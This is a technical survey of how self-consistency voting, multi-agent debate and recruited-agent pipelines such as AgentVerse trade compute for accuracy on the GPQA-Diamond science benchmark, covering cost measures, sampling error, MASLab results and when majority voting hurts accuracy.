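# How self-consistency, debate and recruited-agent pipelines scale with compute on graduate-level science questions

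## The questions, the methods and the ways to count compute

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires computation, so a long answer takes more computation than a short one, and ten answers take about ten times as much as one. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Over the past few years, researchers have proposed many ways to use more of it in the hope of getting better answers.

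The usual baseline, and the method that uses the least compute, is a single chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency draws many answers from the same model and takes a vote. In debate, several copies of the model read and criticise one another's answers. In a recruited-agent pipeline, the model recruits a team of specialists and works through the problem in a loop. These three methods multiply the compute used, sometimes by twenty or more. Hard science questions with known answers are a convenient way to measure how much accuracy the extra compute adds.

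### GPQA-Diamond

David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, in 2023. They paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write four-option questions that an outsider could not answer by searching the web. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. Two other specialists in the same field tried each question in turn, and the writer could revise it once, after feedback from the first. Three skilled non-experts also tried each question, with web access and bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. The project cost about $120,000.

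Experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, while random guessing would score 25%. The experts' agreement with the question's writer rises to 74% if we exclude cases where the expert later described a clear mistake of their own.

These figures describe the full collection. Nearly everyone now uses the Diamond subset, 198 questions that passed a stricter filter. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes these as questions that both experts answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. A question also qualified if one expert was right and the other had made a demonstrable error. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks model scores, gives the 65% and 34% as figures for Diamond. That cannot be right, because allowing at most one correct non-expert in three caps the non-expert average at 33.3%, and the same filter pushes the experts' score well above 65%.

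### Current scores and doubtful answer keys

The best models have nearly saturated GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 page introducing that model, reports 96.0% for it and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis ran Astra independently and got 96.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads the Vals AI table at 95.45%, but that table stops at 1 September, when Vals AI archived the benchmark as saturated. Anthropic already considered it saturated in June, when it reported 94.1% for Claude Mythos 5 and said it planned to stop publishing the score for future models. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the benchmark from its composite index for the same reason.

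A model that scores 96% misses about eight questions, and some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key. Agreement between experts is good evidence that a question has one defensible answer, but an expert can choose the keyed option for the wrong reason, so the Diamond filter reduces the number of bad keys without removing them all. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) comes closest to measuring how many remain. Item response theory is a set of statistical models from educational testing that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. The audit fitted 19,164 benchmark questions and ranked them by how strongly the language models' answers pointed away from the keyed option. Six of the 165 Diamond questions among them (3.6%) crossed the cut-off.

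The six flags do not establish that the keys are wrong. On the flagged questions, weak models typically answered almost at random, while strong ones converged on a single plausible wrong option. A faulty key would produce this pattern, but so would a tempting wrong option, which the question writers set out to create. The audit treats the GPQA keys as correct, and GPQA makes up 0.69% of all flagged questions, slightly less than its 0.86% share of the whole pool. If all six keys were wrong, a perfect solver would score 96.4% on those 165 questions, close to the best models' current scores. But a 96% match with the keys also suggests that few are wrong, unless models have learned the errors along with the correct answers.

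The saturation matters for comparing voting, debate and recruited teams mostly because it limits which models can reveal a difference between them. If a model misses only eight questions, no method can improve its score by more than eight. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scores 50.00% in the Vals AI table and misses 99 questions. Most of the controlled experiments use models of about this strength or weaker. They therefore have room to detect a difference between methods, but they provide less evidence about how the same methods would affect a model like Astra.

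### The methods and their settings

Self-consistency samples multiple chains of thought independently from one model and returns the most common answer. The samples differ because the model picks each token partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. The number of samples is the only setting that determines how much compute the method uses, and *k* samples take *k* calls to the model. Since no sample depends on another, they can all run at once.

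In self-refinement, one agent, meaning one instance of the model with its own prompt and context, answers the question, then rereads and revises its answer in sequential calls. Each revision adds one call, or two if the agent writes its criticism separately from the new answer. The method is a useful control because it shows the effect of rereading without voting or other agents.

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds. A vote or some other rule then decides the final answer. A debate with *n* agents and *r* rounds takes *n* × *r* calls, so the original set-up of three agents and two rounds takes six. The agents answer independently in the first round, so a debate that stops there and takes a vote is the same as self-consistency, and anything debate adds must come from the later rounds.

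Mixture-of-agents arranges the model's calls in layers. In the first layer, several proposers answer the question. In each layer between the first and last, the proposers write new answers based on the previous layer's answers. In the last layer, a single model combines the answers it receives into one. With *m* proposers and *l* layers, this takes *m*(*l* − 1) + 1 calls, which is four for three proposers and two layers, and sixteen for five proposers and four layers. The proposers can be different models, but Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, used one model in every position so that any gain would come from the arrangement and not from a stronger partner.

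In a recruited-agent pipeline, the model first chooses which experts the question needs, such as a spectroscopist and an organic chemist. These agents propose and criticise a solution, which is then evaluated. If it falls short, the cycle can begin again, possibly with a different team. The settings are the number of experts, *a*, and the number of cycles, *T*. If recruiting and evaluating take one call each and every expert speaks once per cycle, each cycle takes *a* + 2 calls and the whole run takes *T*(*a* + 2). Longer discussions within a cycle add calls, and passing the evaluation early reduces them, so the number of calls for a given question is hard to know in advance. AgentVerse is the best-known example. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), whose *MASLab* codebase re-implements more than 20 multi-agent methods under common settings, class AgentVerse as a system in which the agents' roles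 change from question to question but the pattern of who talks to whom does not.

The definition of "multi-agent" varies between papers. Huang and colleagues classify self-consistency and self-refinement as multi-agent systems, while Wunderlich and colleagues treat both as single-agent methods and use them as baselines for multi-agent ones. A claim that multi-agent methods win or lose therefore means little unless the reader knows whether self-consistency is counted among them.

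### Measures of cost

Calls are easy to count and are the natural unit for the formulas above, but they can differ greatly in size. In the Vals AI records, Llama 3.3 70B uses about 1,800 tokens per question, while DeepSeek V4, a newer model that reasons at length, uses about 32,700. One call to DeepSeek V4 therefore uses about as many tokens as 18 calls to Llama 3.3 70B.

Counting generated tokens, the text that a model writes, corrects for this but leaves out the text that the model reads. The omission hardly matters for self-consistency, where each sample reads only the question. It matters a good deal in a debate, where each of *n* agents in a later round reads *n* answers, including its own, so the reading grows with the square of the number of agents. If the agents also keep the earlier rounds in their context, four agents over three rounds write 12 answers and read 48. Total tokens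 include both the text written and the text read. Wunderlich and colleagues note that in mixture-of-agents a model sees only the layer before its own, so extra layers do not lengthen its context.

Comparing compute across models of different sizes requires counting arithmetic operations rather than tokens. A standard model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes nearly nine times as many operations as one from an 8-billion-parameter model. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the count includes only the active parameters.

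Time is harder to determine. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate it from the operations themselves and the transfer of the model's weights from the graphics processor's memory to its computing cores. Parallel work saves transfer time because a single transfer can serve many answers being generated at once, whereas an agent that has to wait for another agent's answer needs new transfers. Measured times also depend heavily on the provider. In the Vals AI table, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both use about 8,400 tokens per question, but Grok takes three and a half minutes and Gemini takes 20 seconds.

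Compute can also be measured by its price, which is what customers notice. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes, with separate rates for cached text, and offers up to twice the speed at twice the price. Reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, which limits how much a debate's long contexts add to its price. Prices also reflect commercial decisions unrelated to computation. The choice among these measures can change which method ranks first.

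However compute is measured, a fair comparison needs either a matched budget, which gives every method the same amount of compute, or a Pareto front. To draw the front, one plots each configuration (five samples, say, or four agents with two rounds) by compute and accuracy, and keeps only those that no other configuration beats on both. In the Vals AI table, Grok 4.6, at 94.70%, is off the front when compute is measured in tokens, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is more accurate and uses fewer. Grok is on the front when compute is measured by price, because its output tokens cost half as much as Gemini's. The front shows how much accuracy each additional unit of compute adds, and where it flattens, more compute adds little. A matched budget compares methods at only one level of compute, and their ranking may well change at another.

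A front somewhat overstates the performance of its configurations because it consists of the best results among many attempts. Wunderlich and colleagues tried 34 configurations, so a configuration can be on the front partly by luck.

### Sampling error on 198 questions

The size of that luck follows from a short formula. If a method has accuracy *p* on *n* questions, each answered once, the standard error of the score is

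√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

and the 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors to either side. With *p* at one half and *n* at 198 the standard error is 3.6 percentage points and the interval is plus or minus 7. One question is worth half a point. A method that scores 53% where another scores 50% has got six more questions right, and on these numbers alone that could easily be chance. Near 96% the interval shrinks to about 2.7 points, which is still wider than the gaps between the leading models. Larger tests help slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many questions. Wunderlich and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader test with 14 subjects and up to ten options per question; at 70% accuracy that gives an interval of plus or minus 2.8 points.

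Running every question several times and averaging the scores reduces the error only a little, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the effect of which questions happened to be in the test. Epoch AI, a research group that reruns benchmarks itself, reports standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points on its GPQA-Diamond scores for models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. It used these results to check whether developers had inflated their published scores, for instance by taking an undisclosed majority vote over many samples, and found no evidence that they had. This matters here because a published score based on such a vote would not be a valid single-answer baseline.

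Two methods that answer the same questions should be compared question by question. Some questions are hard for everything, and when both methods run on the same underlying model they will mostly succeed and fail together. That shared difficulty inflates the error of each score, but it cancels in the difference. Only the questions on which the methods disagree carry information about which is better. If the first method alone is right on *b* of them and the second alone on *c*, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

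√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n*

Suppose that on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, debate gets 22 right that self-consistency misses, self-consistency gets 8 right that debate misses, and both methods are right or both are wrong on the other 168. Debate then leads by 14 questions, or 7.1 percentage points. If we treat the two scores as independent and near 50%, the confidence interval for the difference is plus or minus 9.8 points, wide enough to include zero. If we compare the methods question by question, the interval narrows to plus or minus 5.3 points and excludes zero. This paired calculation requires the number of questions that each method alone got right, which a table of total scores doesn't provide. Counts of 52 and 38, for example, would give the same 14-question lead as 22 and 8, but the paired interval would include zero.

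## Three methods compared on GPQA-Diamond in MASLab

Huang and colleagues used their MASLab codebase to run self-consistency, debate and AgentVerse on GPQA-Diamond, each at several settings, to see which method makes the best use of extra compute. MASLab prepares and scores the test the same way for all three methods, which matters because earlier papers often differed in how they did this.

The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.5 and, by default, limited each call to 2,048 output tokens. This model averages about 1,800 tokens in the Vals AI records, so the limit probably cut off some of the longer answers. Unlike a single call, a vote among several samples can still produce an answer when one of them is cut off. The limit also makes the results a poor guide to newer models that reason at length.

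MASLab varied the number of samples for self-consistency, the numbers of agents and rounds for debate, and the numbers of recruited experts, full cycles and rounds of criticism for AgentVerse.

Two of the methods differ somewhat from their published versions. The original debate code extracted answers by matching strings, which often failed, so Huang and colleagues had a language model combine the agents' final answers instead. They report that this improved debate's performance significantly. A one-round debate in MASLab is therefore not quite the same as self-consistency, because it doesn't end in a vote. AgentVerse's public code has separate versions for particular tests, such as the programming test HumanEval. The MASLab team added a general version for other problems, which they presumably used for GPQA.

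### The compute sweep

Self-consistency and AgentVerse had the best trade-off between compute and accuracy, with most of their points towards the upper left of the results chart, where accuracy is high and compute is low. More compute generally improved accuracy for all three methods. AgentVerse improved most when loop turns increased from 3 to 5, and debate gained more from extra agents than from extra rounds.

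With four recruited experts, going from 3 to 5 turns raises the maximum number of calls per question from 18 to 30, by the formula given earlier. The fourth and fifth turns run only on questions where the evaluator has already rejected three solutions, so the average number of calls rises by less, and any real gain has to come from those questions.

Adding an agent to the debate has two effects that the sweep doesn't separate. The new agent contributes a fresh answer in the first round, whereas an extra round only lets the existing agents revise. The new agent also gives the others one more answer to read. The result therefore doesn't show that debate works mainly by drawing more samples.

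All of these findings come from reading points on a chart, and Huang and colleagues give no scores or error estimates for those points in the text. To judge how large a meaningful difference would be, we need the scores they do print.

### Scores at fixed settings

The same paper compares a dozen methods, each at one fixed setting, on ten benchmarks with two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. The column for this test is labeled only "GPQA", but it must be the Diamond set because the scores match, within rounding, whole numbers of questions out of 198. The percentages can therefore be converted into counts. The first row shows a single call to the model without a chain-of-thought prompt.

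| Method | Llama score | Right, of 198 | Qwen score | Right, of 198 | Both models, of 396 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 48.0% | 95 | 45.0% | 89 | 184 |
| Chain of thought | 53.0% | 105 | 47.0% | 93 | 198 |
| Self-consistency | 52.5% | 104 | 49.0% | 97 | 201 |
| Debate | 51.0% | 101 | 49.0% | 97 | 198 |
| AgentVerse | 51.0% | 101 | 46.0% | 91 | 192 |

With Llama, a single chain of thought did at least as well as self-consistency, debate and AgentVerse, which all use more compute. With Qwen, self-consistency and debate each got four more questions right than chain of thought, and AgentVerse got two fewer. Across both models, debate and chain of thought got the same total number of questions right.

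The paired interval from the previous section is unreliable for leads this small, but a simpler test works. If two methods are equally good, each question that only one of them gets right is like a coin toss between them. Five tosses will all favour the same method, whichever it is, about 6% of the time, and six will do so about 3% of the time. A lead of fewer than six questions can therefore never be significant at the usual 5% level.

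With Llama, the three methods are within three questions of each other, so their order is uninformative. With Qwen, self-consistency and debate each answer six more questions correctly than AgentVerse. Either lead would be statistically significant only if AgentVerse had also failed every question the leading method missed, which is implausible because the methods sample their answers at random.

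The largest gap in the table is chain of thought's ten-question lead over a single call with Llama. It would pass the test if the two methods disagreed on at most 20 questions, which at 20 would mean a split of 15 to 5. But two runs of Llama with the same prompt could easily differ on that many. They would differ on about 20 if Llama had an even chance of being right on just 40 of the 198 questions. So even this gap, the most believable in the table, may be partly luck.

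DyLAN, another method in the comparison, shows how much the ranking can change with the model. It adjusts its team of agents as they work. With Llama, it has the highest GPQA score of all twelve methods, at 54.0%. With Qwen, it scores 43.4% and ranks eleventh, below a single call.

Debate compares better with self-consistency on the other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, it beats self-consistency 73.6% to 70.6% with Llama and 74.0% to 73.0% with Qwen. On SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, the two tie with Llama, and self-consistency leads 28.3% to 26.9% with Qwen. Averaged over all ten benchmarks, debate leads 62.4% to 61.6% with Llama and trails 63.6% to 63.8% with Qwen. AgentVerse averages 61.2% with both models, which is better than a single call to Llama but worse than a single call to Qwen.

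The best multi-agent method beats a single call by 4.7 points on average with Llama but by only 1.7 with Qwen. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama may simply be better at collaborating. But some of the difference has nothing to do with collaboration, because a chain-of-thought prompt alone adds 2.2 points to Llama's average and 0.5 to Qwen's. Measured against chain of thought, the best method's advantage is 2.5 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, so the difference that collaboration might explain shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.3.

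### Costs at fixed settings

For these methods, the paper reports token use alongside accuracy only on GAIA, a test of AI assistants with 165 questions in the version used here. GAIA questions often require searching the web or opening files, and self-consistency, debate and AgentVerse ran without tools for either, so their low scores are to be expected. Their token use on GAIA is still a useful guide to how much compute they need.

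With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, self-consistency used about 6 times as many tokens as a single call, debate about 9 times as many and AgentVerse about 14 times as many. With the larger GPT-4.1, the multiples were roughly 8, 9 and 12. AgentVerse used the most tokens with both models, so it has to be more accurate than the other two to be equally worthwhile.

On GAIA with GPT-4.1-mini, AgentVerse answered 32 questions correctly, debate 29 and self-consistency 25. With GPT-4.1, debate got 41 right, AgentVerse stayed at 32, and self-consistency got 28, the same as a single call. Debate was cheaper and more accurate than AgentVerse with the stronger model, the opposite of the result with Llama in the GPQA-Diamond sweep. GAIA is a very different test, and a nine-question lead could be chance, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that the sweep's ranking holds for other models and tasks.

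### How much of the sweep could be luck

The coin-toss reasoning also applies to the points on the sweep's chart. Suppose again that Llama has an even chance on 40 questions and always gives the same result on the rest. Across ten runs of one unchanged configuration, the best and worst would typically be about ten questions apart, or five percentage points. That is as large as the gap between a single call and chain of thought with Llama. Voting over more samples wouldn't help on those 40 questions, because a vote between two evenly matched answers would still pick each one half the time.

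The general upward trend draws on many configurations across three methods, so a few lucky runs are unlikely to have produced it. The jump from 3 to 5 loop turns is more vulnerable to noise. It is a single comparison, and Huang and colleagues mention it because it was the largest improvement among the AgentVerse settings they tried. The largest of several noisy improvements is usually an overestimate. The comparison also comes from one model and doesn't show whether a sixth or seventh turn would help.

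The claim about the best trade-off falls somewhere in between. Consistently higher points for one method than another with the same compute would be decent evidence, even if no single pair of points differed significantly. But the points aren't independent, because every configuration answers the same 198 questions with the same model. If Llama happens to do well on this test when run as a recruited team, all of AgentVerse's points will be higher.

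### Model size and format errors

In a separate sweep over model size, Huang and colleagues tested a single-agent baseline and three multi-agent methods, including debate and AgentVerse, on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They used the 7-, 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5. Accuracy generally rose with model size for every method. Debate performed best overall, with particularly strong gains on GPQA-Diamond.

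This is consistent with the compute sweep, where debate had the weaker trade-off between accuracy and compute. The size sweep ranks methods by accuracy alone, regardless of how much compute they use, and it uses a different family of models. Whether we compare accuracy or efficiency matters a lot, since debate looks like the best method in the size sweep and the least efficient in the compute sweep.

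AgentVerse scored far below the other methods on MMLU-Pro with the 7B and 14B models. The team inspected the outputs and found that these models often failed to follow the required format. These failures tend to start at the recruiting step, where the model must list a set number of experts in a form the program can read. If it writes the list some other way, the run can end without an answer, even if the model could have solved the problem on its own.

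The team then sorted AgentVerse's failures with the 14B model into wrong answers and format errors. Format errors made up 52.89% of the failures on MMLU-Pro and 57.44% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For GPQA-Diamond, the paper reports 79.66% wrong answers and 22.34% format errors. These figures add up to 102%, so at least one is a misprint.

The first figure is probably correct. It matches 94 wrong answers out of 118 failures, which would leave 24 format errors (20.34%) and an overall score of 40%, a reasonable result for a 14B model. If the second figure were correct, the closest match would be 21 format errors out of 94 failures. AgentVerse would then have scored 52.5% with the 14B model, well above its 46.0% with the 72B model. If the first figure is correct, AgentVerse failed 24 of the 198 questions because of format errors. Had it answered those as accurately as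 the rest, it would have gotten about 11 more questions right, a larger gain than any difference between methods in the table above.

*X-MAS* (2025), which shares some researchers with MASLab, ran AgentVerse and debate with a range of models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, AgentVerse scored 2.40% on a set of mathematics problems, while debate scored 79.20%. The model could solve most of the problems in debate, so the AgentVerse pipeline must have caused the low score.

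The same study also tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. With this model, AgentVerse scored 0.00% and debate 26.67% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. On SciBench they scored 5.60% and 41.60%. The gap was only 5.6 points on medical questions, at 44.40% against 50.00%, so AgentVerse could work with this model on some tasks. *X-MAS* doesn't trace the cause of the very low scores. They look like the format failures in MASLab, and a reasoning model that runs out of tokens before producing the required list would have the same effect.

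Including AgentVerse in the GPQA-Diamond sweep requires a model that can run it reliably, as Llama-3.3-70B apparently can. With another model, a low AgentVerse score might mean that recruiting specialists is a bad idea, or only that the program could not read the model's list of specialists. Distinguishing between the two requires a count of format errors.

### The scoring rule

Format also matters when a program decides whether the final answer is correct. Huang and colleagues scored the same methods on MATH in five ways, with Llama-3.3-70B as the model. Two of these ways use a language model to compare the answer with the key, and the other three apply fixed rules to the text. All five are the same as, or close to, ones used in earlier work.

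AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model extracted its answer and compared it with the key, but 25.6% under a text-matching rule from the original MATH benchmark. Switching from the language model to the rule in DyLAN's code moved MAV, a method that adds agents to verify candidate answers, from first place to tenth, and DyLAN from fifth to third.

When the team checked the scoring by hand, the two language-model scorers agreed with human judgement more than 98% of the time. The best fixed rule agreed 65.65% of the time, and the rule that gave AgentVerse 25.6% agreed only 27.29% of the time. AgentVerse's higher score is therefore much closer to the truth. An older paper that used one of these rules could have reported a fifty-point gap between two methods that solved the same number of problems.

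MASLab's default scorer is xVerify, a language model with about 9 billion parameters, trained to compare answers with answer keys. It agreed with the human checkers on 98.35% of the MATH answers. Multiple-choice questions are probably easier to score, since xVerify only has to identify which of four options a method chose. Even at the MATH error rate, it would misjudge only about three GPQA-Diamond questions per method, but the gap between self-consistency and debate with Llama is no larger than that.

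### What would settle the ranking

MASLab gives reasonable evidence that, with a model as strong as Llama-3.3-70B, all three methods can use extra compute to gain some accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The fixed-setting scores also make a very large gap between the methods, such as fifteen points, unlikely. They can't establish which method is best, because noise would hide a real advantage of three points. If two methods disagreed on a fifth of the questions, an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference would require about 1,700 questions.

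Results for each question would allow a paired comparison, which makes better use of the same set of questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MetaAgent (GPQA-Diamond)* provides such results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, taken from the logs of a different multi-agent study. Self-consistency scored 55.4%, chain of thought 50.0%, a direct answer 47.8% and debate 44.4%. This looks like stronger evidence against debate than anything in MASLab, since debate scored below even the direct answer and 11 points below self-consistency.

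The headline scores are not quite comparable, though. The unrounded self-consistency score, 0.5537, matches 98 correct answers out of 177, but no whole number of correct answers out of 198 or out of the 200 questions that Stanford AIMS Lab lists. This suggests that about 20 questions have no recorded result for self-consistency. If those runs failed and we count them as wrong, its score drops to about 49.5%, level with chain of thought and only ten questions ahead of debate. A fair comparison of self-consistency and debate would use only the questions with results for both, and would first require finding out why the other results are missing.

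## The case for independent samples and a vote

MASLab's scores don't establish a ranking of the three methods. When accuracy is this close, the simplest method is a reasonable default, and self-consistency is much simpler than the other two. It needs no roles, critic or rules for passing messages. Because the samples are independent, a vote over twenty takes about as long as the slowest sample, given enough hardware. A persuasive wrong answer in one sample also can't affect the others. A format error loses only one vote, whereas in AgentVerse it can end the run.

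*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that voting did better on MATH, AIME and GPQA than mixture-of-agents, sequential revision or best-of-N, in which a scoring model picks one answer from many. This held for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but the study ran sequential revision only once because it takes a lot of compute, so the comparison with that method is noisy.

### Origins

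Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. They drew 40 samples per question and compared the vote with a single chain of thought in which the model always picks its most likely next token. With Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This cut errors by about 41% on the first test and 24% on the second. Multiple choice limits how many different wrong answers are possible, which may explain part of the difference.

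Two years later, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, applied the same method to more models and tasks. They call each sample an agent. With 40 samples, Llama2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that Llama2-70B scored with one answer. Sampling the smaller model is an inefficient way to reach this accuracy, because its 40 answers take about seven times as much computation as one equally long answer from the larger model.

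Li and colleagues also compared voting with debate, using three models on five tests. Voting scored higher in 13 of the 15 cases, tied in one and lost in one. But voting used 40 samples, and a debate in its original form takes only six calls, so voting probably used far more compute.

### What a vote converges to

As the number of samples for a question grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote selects the answer the model is most likely to give. The vote's accuracy on the question therefore tends to 100% if that answer is correct and to zero if it is wrong, even if the model often produces the correct answer.

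As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting over a whole test approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. The expected accuracy of a single sample is the model's probability of giving the correct answer, averaged over the questions. Voting with many samples helps if that share is higher than this average.

With enough samples, a vote can settle on the correct answer even if each sample has well below a 50% chance of being correct. On a four-option question, that chance must be above 25%, and anything above 50% is enough. Between those figures, the result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose each sample has a 40% chance of being correct. If the other 60% is spread evenly over the three wrong options, a vote of three samples is right 44.8% of the time (with ties broken at random), and more samples move this towards 100%.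 If the whole 60% falls on one tempting wrong option, a vote of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and more samples move this towards zero. The second case should be common on GPQA because its wrong options are tempting.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the favourable case well, using an example in which the correct answer has a probability of 30%, but it also states that self-consistency's accuracy always rises with the number of samples. That holds only if the losses on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong don't outweigh the gains on the others.

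Coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is right, always rises with more samples. If each sample is right with probability *p*, at least one of *N* samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows if *p* is above zero. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) uses the difference between coverage and voting to explain why varying the prompts can help a method that picks the best sample but do nothing for a vote, or even harm it. More varied samples raise coverage, but they improve the vote only if they make the correct answer more likely than each wrong answer. Coverage is a very weak standard on four-option questions, since 16 random guesses include the correct option 99% of the time.

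### An example in which more samples hurt

Consider a test of two-choice questions. On half of them, the model is right with probability 0.85, and on the other half with probability 0.4. A majority vote then has the following accuracy.

| Samples | First half (0.85) | Second half (0.4) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
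| 11 | 99.7% | 24.7% | 62.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.0% | 51.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy rises at first, then falls below that of a single answer. To see why, take a question on which each sample is correct with probability *p*, and suppose that 2*m* − 1 samples have voted and two more arrive. The two can change the winner only if the leading answer is one vote ahead and both new samples go to the other answer. Sometimes this turns a wrong result into a right one, and sometimes the reverse. The net change in accuracy is

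C(2*m* − 1, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^*m* × (2*p* − 1)

where C(2*m* − 1, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* samples out of 2*m* − 1. The last factor makes the change positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor controls how quickly the changes die away, and it shrinks most slowly when *p* is close to one half. The questions at 0.85 gain nearly everything they can from the first few samples, while those at 0.4 go on losing accuracy for a long time.

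With equal halves, adding two more samples helps when 0.7 × 0.1275^*m* exceeds 0.2 × 0.24^*m*, which is true for *m* below 1.98. Going from one sample to three (*m* = 1) therefore helps, while going from three to five (*m* = 2) narrowly fails to help.

This two-group model comes from Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, who derive a general formula for the best number of samples. If a fraction *α* of the questions have correct-answer probability *p*₁, above one half, and the rest have *p*₂, below it, then in cases like this one, where accuracy first rises and then falls, the best number is

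*K*\* = 2 × ln[ *α*/(1 − *α*) × (2*p*₁ − 1)/(1 − 2*p*₂) ] / ln[ *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) ]

In the example, this gives 3.96. Four samples with ties broken at random are exactly as accurate as three, so three is the best choice.

Other mixtures produce the opposite curve. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.65 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half, accuracy falls from 37.5% with one sample to 37.3% with three, then rises towards 50%. This happens because accuracy falls quickly on the hard questions and rises slowly on the easier ones.

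Real models can show the same rise and fall. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 factual claims with four possible verdicts, and its accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls was almost certain to pick the wrong one.

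They also devised a way to predict the curve from a few samples. For each question in a training set with known answers, they fit a curve that approaches either 0 or 1 exponentially as calls are added, and then average the curves. On AVeriTeC, fits at six call counts between 2 and 100 closely predicted accuracy at other counts. The predicted best number of calls matched the observed one on every artificial test they built, but they designed those tests to have two groups of questions. The method picks one number of calls for the whole test and cannot identify which of a user's questions belong to the group that voting harms.

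### Accuracy against sample count on GPQA-Diamond

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, come closest to measuring the limit of voting on GPQA-Diamond. They drew at least 80 answers per question from each of six open reasoning models and used them to estimate the accuracy of a single answer and of a vote over unlimited answers.

| Model | One answer | Unlimited vote | Gain in points |
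|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 72.2% | 8.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 65.8% | 72.7% | 6.9 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 58.4% | 62.6% | 4.2 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 67.0% | 70.7% | 3.7 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 72.0% | 73.2% | 1.2 |

Voting improves every model's accuracy, by 4.5 points on average, so on this test its gains on some questions outweigh its losses on others. But even with unlimited samples, these models choose the wrong option on more than a quarter of the questions. A single answer from the Qwen model is about as accurate as a vote among unlimited answers from GPT-OSS-20B.

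Much of the gain seems to come from the first few samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per question from eight open models. On GPQA-Diamond, going from one sample to eight added an average of 5.3 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 for the other four. Eight samples brought as large an improvement as the average unlimited vote in the table, but the reasoning models differ, so we can't subtract one gain from the other. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B writes about 9,500 tokens per GPQA-Diamond answer, so eight answers take about 76,000.

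Small models without long reasoning gain less, and more slowly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples per question on all 198 questions. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Doubling the samples from 32 to 64 still added 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama, so accuracy had not quite leveled off. But on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the results, Qwen gained nothing.

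In the paper's headline result, a vote of 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions with Qwen and 65.7% with Llama. These figures follow largely from the models' low scores. If a large vote is right on 37% of questions, the model's most likely answer is wrong on roughly the other 63%, and a vote must be less accurate than a single sample on nearly all of those. Voting still raises average accuracy because the losses are usually small (a question the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most ten points) and some of the gains are very large, up to 66 points with Qwen and 70 with Llama.

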